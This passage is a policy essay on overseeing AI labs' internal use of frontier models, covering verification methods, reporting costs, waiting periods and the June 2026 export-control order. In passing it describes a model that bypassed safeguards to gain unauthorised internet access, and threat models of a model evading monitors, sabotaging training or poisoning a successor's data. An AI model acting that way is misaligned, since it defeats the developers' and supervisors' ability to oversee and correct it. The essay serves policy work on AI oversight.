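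A rule should therefore compare the current model with the last version that somebody outside the development team assessed. The rule would achieve little if developers could reset the comparison by approving their own work. With a limit of 10%, the fifth increase of 2% would trigger a new assessment, because 1.02⁵ is 1.104. When a lab copies a model and adapts it for another purpose, the copy should keep the original's count.

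The supervisor should track more than capability, since small changes of different kinds also multiply. Suppose a model's workload grows from 1,000 to 1,200 tasks a day, and the share that no human reviews rises from 10% to 12%. Each figure has grown by 20%, but the number of unreviewed tasks has grown by 44%, from 100 to 144. The supervisor should set limits for a few combined measures like this one, much as EU rules set numerical thresholds for changes to banks' models.

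IAPS relies on quarterly reports to catch an accumulation of small changes, and says that one new tool or a revised system prompt normally shouldn't require its own report. A quarterly check is a useful backstop, but a lab could easily make twenty such changes within a quarter. ARI would require notice of a material change within four business days. That is too little time to write a good safety case but enough to write a notice, so a lab could send the notice within four business days and IAPS's full update within 14 days.

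### Checking a report without taking the lab's word

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the idea behind California's law is to trust companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The verification is still weak, and they say California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

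Much of the technology for checking already exists. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control how companies run AI models, and found commercial technology in use for fifteen of them. But Ansari assumed a cooperative company and users of limited ability in these ratings. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

#### Logs and sampling

Logging is a mature technology. A lab can record what a model did, which version did it and who asked, and keep the records for inspection. To make later edits detectable, it can send the supervisor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters any entry. The supervisor doesn't need to hold the log. But a fingerprint can't reveal an action that the lab never recorded, which was the problem in Anthropic's filter failure.

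An examiner can choose tasks at random from the logs and trace each one from the request to the final result. By the rule of three, a random sample of 300 tasks without a violation would put the violation rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. Random sampling is ordinary auditing practice and would work now. The examiner has to draw the sample, because a lab could choose flattering cases. For very rare events, such as one sabotage attempt in a million tasks, a targeted search is better.

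#### Compute accounts

A supervisor could compare the computing power a lab has with the uses it reports. Suppose a lab has 100,000 AI chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the lab accounts for 65 million. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the missing 7 million hours come to about 10²⁵ operations, enough to train an undisclosed model at the EU's threshold. Chips also break down or sit idle, so the supervisor would have to learn how large a gap is normal.

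The accounting is simple, but governments haven't yet put it into practice. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), found that the compute rules it examined relied on figures reported by the companies. None of the rules included an independent technical way to check whether those figures were accurate or whether a company had left out a training run. Cloud providers could supply separate records, but a lab that owns its data centres would have to give the supervisor access to its own records. Anthropic cancelled the related check that METR had planned.

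#### Interviews

Interviews are the oldest of these methods, and bank examiners use them routinely. METR's interviews at Anthropic showed that they can work in a lab too. They are especially useful for finding out whether staff follow a written procedure, or how much staff depend on a model. The supervisor should choose whom to interview and talk to engineers without their managers present. People can be wrong about their own work, so an examiner would want to check their answers against the logs.

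#### Proof of which model ran

A lab might report on a well-behaved model and use a different one. Cryptography could help expose this. The lab would give the supervisor a fingerprint of the reported model's weights, and later prove that a particular output came from those weights.

In one method, the chip signs a statement about the software and model it has loaded. Commercial chips can already do something like this, but the supervisor has to trust the chip's security. Reliably linking the statement to every output of a large system also takes more work. Ansari's list of threats includes a company that subverts such a statement or lies about which model it is running.

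A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this reliance on the chip by showing mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing the weights. For large models, producing one takes far more computing power than running the model, so this is still a research method. An examiner could more easily rerun a sample of tasks inside the lab, using the weights that match the fingerprint. Small numerical differences between chips can change the output, so the examiner would need an agreed tolerance.

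Even a perfect proof covers only the outputs the examiner checks. It can't show that the lab has no other model, which is why the compute accounts matter. Examiners also need to check whether the lab ran the tests it promised. ARI points out that outside tests can show that a model has crossed a threshold without any response from its developer, while an examination can show that the developer never tested the model.

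### What reporting costs

#### Trade secrets

A competitor could learn a lot about how a lab works from a good report. Kwon and Casper accept this concern as legitimate, but note that regulators in other industries can verify secret information without publishing it. ARI would keep the filings confidential and have the government publish a yearly summary of all companies together. IAPS would allow redactions in the public version, but says a lab shouldn't be able to cite confidentiality alone to withhold important safety information from a regulator legally entitled to see it.

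States may also want to share reports with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. This would save companies from explaining the same model repeatedly, but each additional agency with access could leak a report.

#### A target for spies

The same report could show a foreign intelligence service which model to steal and who has access to it. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a 2025 IAPS paper by Acharya and Delaney, describes these models as a prime target and the industry's security as probably insufficient. It recommends that the US government learn more about the models through expanded evaluations and use intelligence to help defend the labs. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says the labs' current security can probably stop criminal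 groups, but not well-resourced states.

A government office with weaker security than the labs would make this worse. The safest arrangement is to keep weights, raw logs and detailed descriptions of defences at the lab, where examiners can read them, and send only fingerprints and summaries elsewhere. IAPS also proposes a separate confidential annex for information about insider threats, such as how the lab vets staff and monitors access.

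IAPS also notes that a misbehaving model might read the report. The model could use a detailed account of what the monitors miss to evade them. Labs should keep these reports out of training data and away from the models they describe.

#### The burden on research

If every experiment needed a safety case, researchers would run fewer experiments, including ones that make models safer. IAPS therefore wants report length to depend on how much the risk has grown. A routine quarterly report could mostly confirm the previous one, with new figures for access, use and incidents, and labs could reuse recent tests that were still valid. ARI would limit the burden by covering only a handful of developers and letting the law expire after nine years unless Congress renews it.

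A model that a few researchers study in isolation could need just one line in the inventory, which software could fill in. Model organisms, which are built to be dangerous, would often qualify for this lighter treatment because they have no reason to access production code. The lighter treatment should end when the lab starts to use a model's output in a product or to train another model, even if the researchers still call the work an experiment.

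## Should anyone outside the lab be able to stop internal use?

A supervisor that learns of a dangerous model from a lab's report can do little unless it has the power to restrict the model's use. As of December 2026, Congress hasn't given any agency that power over internally deployed models. In June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and some Anthropic employees also lost access. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would let the government block internal use under a defined procedure. Some critics want stricter rules, while others see no need for such a law.

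### Amodei's proposal

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or deploying one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would also test the models. Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic now voluntarily admits, would have a legal right to roughly the same access as an employee.

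The government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a "well-defined administrative process" so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. He would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI's leaders made a similar proposal the same day, that labs should prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

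#### The waiting period

The speed limit is the most specific part of the proposal. For 60 to 90 days, a lab couldn't use a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could later make the period much longer.

Labs have used AI for years to filter training data and make their chips more efficient, and Amodei sees nothing wrong with that. The danger is that a model builds its successor alone, and that successor builds another, without any human understanding the process. It is hard to say how much automation between these extremes is too much. A waiting period avoids that question because it limits only when a lab can use a model for this work.

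Anthropic will voluntarily try a shorter version. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, it will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on the capabilities of later models. It has also postponed pretraining its next model until at least January.

If the waiting period had started on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first got Mythos Preview, a 14-day wait would have ended on 10 March and a 90-day wait on 25 May, seven weeks after the public announcement. But if the waiting period starts only when training is finished, staff could use unfinished versions for research in the meantime. The law would also have to count small improvements together.

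### How much time would a wait buy?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has estimated the effects. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median delays.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
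| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only significant improvements, so it might achieve less. The medians also come from wide ranges of possible results and depend on a forecast, which nobody can check yet, of how much AI will speed up research.

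If a lab has to wait 90 days to use a new model, its research is delayed by less than 90 days, because it can keep using its older model. Suppose research goes 1.6 times as fast with the older model as it would without AI, and would go twice as fast with the new one. During the wait, the lab does work that would take 144 days without AI, instead of the 180 days' worth it could have done with the new model. Once it can use the new model, it needs 18 days to do the remaining 36 days' worth, so the wait delays its research by 18 days.

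The loss is larger when models improve faster. If the older model doubles the speed of research and the new one would quadruple it, the lab falls behind by 180 days' worth of work and needs 45 days to catch up. The losses also add up from one model to the next. This may be why Lifland's delays are longer for the later milestone.

In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs used the time for safety work. A two-month delay falls far short of that. If Amodei is right about how much time is needed, the agency's power to extend the delay matters more than the delay's initial length.

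Even a short wait would give outsiders time to examine a model before it influenced its successor. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day or 60-day one.

Delaying a training run seems to achieve less. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though that estimate is probably slightly too low. The lab continues its research during the delay, using all the models it already has.

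### Release it first

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel would require public access during the waiting period. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he proposes that no model be used to help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. A lab could take as long as it liked to prepare the release.

Patel expects that labs will otherwise release less and less of their best work. A release requires filters, a user interface, legal checks and agreements with cloud companies, which take effort away from research. A lab close to building a far stronger model may not think the revenue is worth that effort. Public use would help researchers find faults, show people how capable AI has become, and keep one company from secretly pulling ahead.

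Some people at the labs reportedly think the strongest models are already too dangerous to release. Patel argues that a model its maker can't trust with the public is even less fit to build the next model, since it could poison the training data or leave security holes for its successor. Patel thinks a lab has to solve all the problems of a safe release before it can trust a model to build the next one.

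#### Does the argument cover misuse?

The case for stopping internal use is convincing if the danger is that the model will act against its developers' intentions. A lab that suspects its model of sabotage shouldn't let it write training code, whether or not the public has access to the model.

But a model can also be too dangerous to release because it would obey people who want to do harm. Suppose one person in a million would use AI to build a biological weapon. Among 100 million users there would be about 100 such people. In a lab with 2,000 employees, the expected number is 0.002, and the lab can vet its staff. An obedient model might therefore be fairly safe with a few trusted researchers even if it would be very dangerous in public. The lab has to stop determined strangers from tricking the model before releasing it, but may not have to solve that problem before using it for research.

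Patel argues that monitors too weak to catch a user making a bioweapon can't be trusted to catch AI agents sabotaging a training run. This is partly right, since both tasks may depend on reading the model's reasoning and actions. But inside the lab, engineers can also review the model's code and cut off its internet access. A lab loses much of that advantage if thousands of employees use the model and the model can launch training runs without approval.

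Patel would let the public version refuse to do advanced AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up during the 90 days. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the public test less informative. Users would learn how the model behaves with safeguards and narrow permissions, but very little about how it behaves when it designs experiments inside the lab.

The rule might also make releases less safe. If researchers can't use a model until 90 days after its release, managers have a strong reason to declare its safeguards ready. Letting licensed testers and embedded evaluators use the model during the wait would avoid this pressure without exposing the model to anonymous users, but it would do less to inform the public, which is one of Patel's main aims.

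### Limits on research compute

The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods but doubts they are enough. It would rather cap the computing power labs may use for AI research and development than have officials judge case by case whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are hard to avoid when the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block a model, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

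Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 of them for research. Capping research at 20,000 chips would cut the lab's research compute by two thirds, and the lab could use the 40,000 freed chips to serve customers. The supervisor would need to know how the lab uses its chips, but wouldn't need to predict what its next model might do.

A cap on computing power for research gets weaker as methods improve. If researchers find a way to run the same experiments with half the computing power, 20,000 chips will do the work of 40,000. Labs would also have a reason to label research as something else, for example by counting the AI agents that design experiments as ordinary office software. If the cap exempted safety research, labs would label some capability research as safety research. To enforce the cap, a supervisor would need the kind of check on computing power that Anthropic cancelled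 during METR's assessment.

A cap also slows harmless and dangerous research alike, and a dangerous model can keep running under it. A cap could therefore supplement the power to stop a particular model, but not replace that power.

AI Futures Project's wider plan is more drastic. *How to pace the US frontier* lists four options, starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that labs use only internally. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slower progress, which in turn requires an agreement with China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

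### The case against a power to stop

#### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies get rules they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen. He added that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

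Sacks also objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). This is a good argument against a low threshold, but a law could avoid much of the problem by covering only companies that spend very large sums on training, as ARI's blueprint does.

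The charge that Anthropic only wants to protect its lead fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. A startup might struggle to pay for licensed testers and room for embedded evaluators. But the waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so it mostly slows the leading labs and gives their rivals time to catch up.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks has also asked why labs need the government's permission to slow down. They don't, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have recently delayed training voluntarily. Lotz reported that OpenAI did so in September after one of its models bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. But a lab that waits alone may lose ground to one that doesn't, and it can end the delay whenever the disadvantage becomes too great. Amodei argues that only a law can make every lab comply.

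#### China

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that in the spring Trump delayed an executive order that would have set up voluntary reporting on advanced models, saying it might threaten America's lead over China. Amodei shares this concern and gives it as a reason to oppose a pause.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's answer, which is that the US has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills for this purpose. Lifland agrees that the American lead is limited, and concludes that a long slowdown needs an agreement between the two countries.

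The objection that delay would help China catch up is much stronger against a pause of several years than against a wait of about two months. It is weaker still against a power to block one dangerous model. A lab's lead over China also depends on security. If Chinese spies steal a model's weights, China gains much more than two months, so a lab that uses a waiting period to improve its security may protect its lead.

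#### Competence

Few people are qualified to decide when the government should stop a lab from using a model internally. Sacks thinks developers should be responsible for safety and told CBS News that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Yet he defended the government when it intervened against Anthropic in June. That intervention is the best available evidence of how officials use such a power without clear rules.

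### The order of June 2026

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it would need a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Officials normally use such letters for goods like advanced chips. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented. The law firm notes that the department had previously advised companies that remote access to software wasn't an export.

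Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers within hours. The letter didn't order a complete shutdown, but Anthropic couldn't separate customers by nationality at short notice.

#### Did it reach internal use?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the directive covered the company's own foreign staff, so it restricted some internal use. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's country. A second letter on 26 June exempted these employees for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown. By 1 July, the department had withdrawn the controls on both models.

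The order didn't restrict American citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic's American staff could legally have kept using Mythos 5 to build its successor, while a Canadian colleague on a work visa couldn't have used it to fix a safeguard. Anthropic said it was removing access for "all users" but didn't say whether that included its American staff. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such controls might bar some of the researchers needed to solve the problem.

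The episode shows that the US government can interrupt internal use, at least until a court decides otherwise. But the tool it used depends on employees' nationality, which has little to do with how dangerous a model's work is. A lab with an entirely American staff could have continued using its model internally.

#### Discretion without procedure

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said the flaw could make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor, already known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

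Outsiders had no good way to decide who was right. The letter gave no specific reasons, and the government didn't publish it, though Bloomberg did four days later. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agencies had conducted a review and that none was required (S&P Global (2026)). The digital rights group EFF pointed out that models with similar hacking abilities stayed on sale. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

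The order may still have been right. If the flaw was as serious as Sacks said, acting within hours was better than holding a hearing. An official also told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release.

The lack of procedure did harm either way. Other labs couldn't learn from the letter what they had to fix in their own models. Because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, some people suspected that the government was punishing the company, and the government offered no public reasoning to rebut them. It lifted the controls after Anthropic made security commitments, but there was no published standard for judging whether they were enough.

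*What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* suggests that this approach may be far worse than an agency that approves models in advance. Anthropic, which was not a neutral party, said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Approval, notice or an order afterwards

A law could make a lab wait for a supervisor's permission before using a new model internally. It could instead require the lab to give notice and let the supervisor object by a deadline, or let the supervisor step in only after seeing a problem.

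| | Prior approval | Notice with a right to object | Order after the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The lab waits for a decision, however long it takes | The lab waits for a fixed period unless the supervisor objects | The lab doesn't wait |
| Most likely error | Holding up harmless models | Missing a danger in a short review | Acting after the model has already shaped its successor |
| Supervisor's exposure to blame | High if an approved model causes harm | Moderate, because the record shows whether it objected | High for disruption if it acts, and for harm if it doesn't |

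Suppose the labs want to use 20 new models internally in a year, one of which is dangerous, and a full review takes 60 days. If every model needs approval, the 19 harmless ones wait a total of 1,140 days. If labs instead give 14 days' notice, and the supervisor objects to the dangerous model and two harmless ones, 17 harmless models wait 14 days and two wait 74 days, for a total of 386 days. That is about a third as long, and the supervisor can concentrate on three models instead of 20.

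This works only if the supervisor identifies the dangerous model within 14 days. Otherwise, the notice does little more than tell the supervisor that the model exists. A longer notice period would help, and Amodei's 60 to 90 days could serve as one. During that time, the lab could use the model for other work but not for improving its successors.

The ECB has also moved towards faster decisions on changes to banks' models, but it limits what a bank can save before an inspection. A lab's equivalent would be to give a new model no more permissions than the previous one until the review is over.

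Orders issued after a problem is found work poorly for models used only inside a lab. In June, the government acted because another company had tried a public model and demonstrated a flaw. Nobody outside the lab can test an internal model, so a supervisor would have to rely on logs, embedded evaluators or employees who speak up. By the time the supervisor acts, the model may have written code or training data for the next one, and withdrawing the model doesn't undo that work.

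#### Who takes the blame?

Requiring prior approval encourages officials to delay, because they can expect an investigation if they approve a model that later causes a disaster. The lab will complain if they delay a harmless model, but the public never sees the research that didn't happen. However, a powerful lab that is losing money every week can press hard for approval. Approval might also help a lab defend itself in court. Amodei would prevent this by keeping companies liable for carelessness even if they have complied with the law.

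If supervisors can intervene only after a model is in use, they may keep waiting for better evidence, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did. They are especially unlikely to be blamed for not acting when the model is used only internally, because the public doesn't know there was anything to stop. A notice that gives the supervisor a deadline to object makes it harder to put off a decision. If the supervisor also had to record its reasons for not objecting, a later inquiry could find out whether it had missed the danger or had seen it and chosen not to act.

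Some emergencies require action before a deadline passes, so a supervisor would still need the power to act at once. The June order suggests some limits on that power. The supervisor could be required to give the lab written reasons with any such order, let staff keep using the model to repair it, and defend its evidence before a judge within days. The supervisor's order could also expire after two weeks unless renewed.
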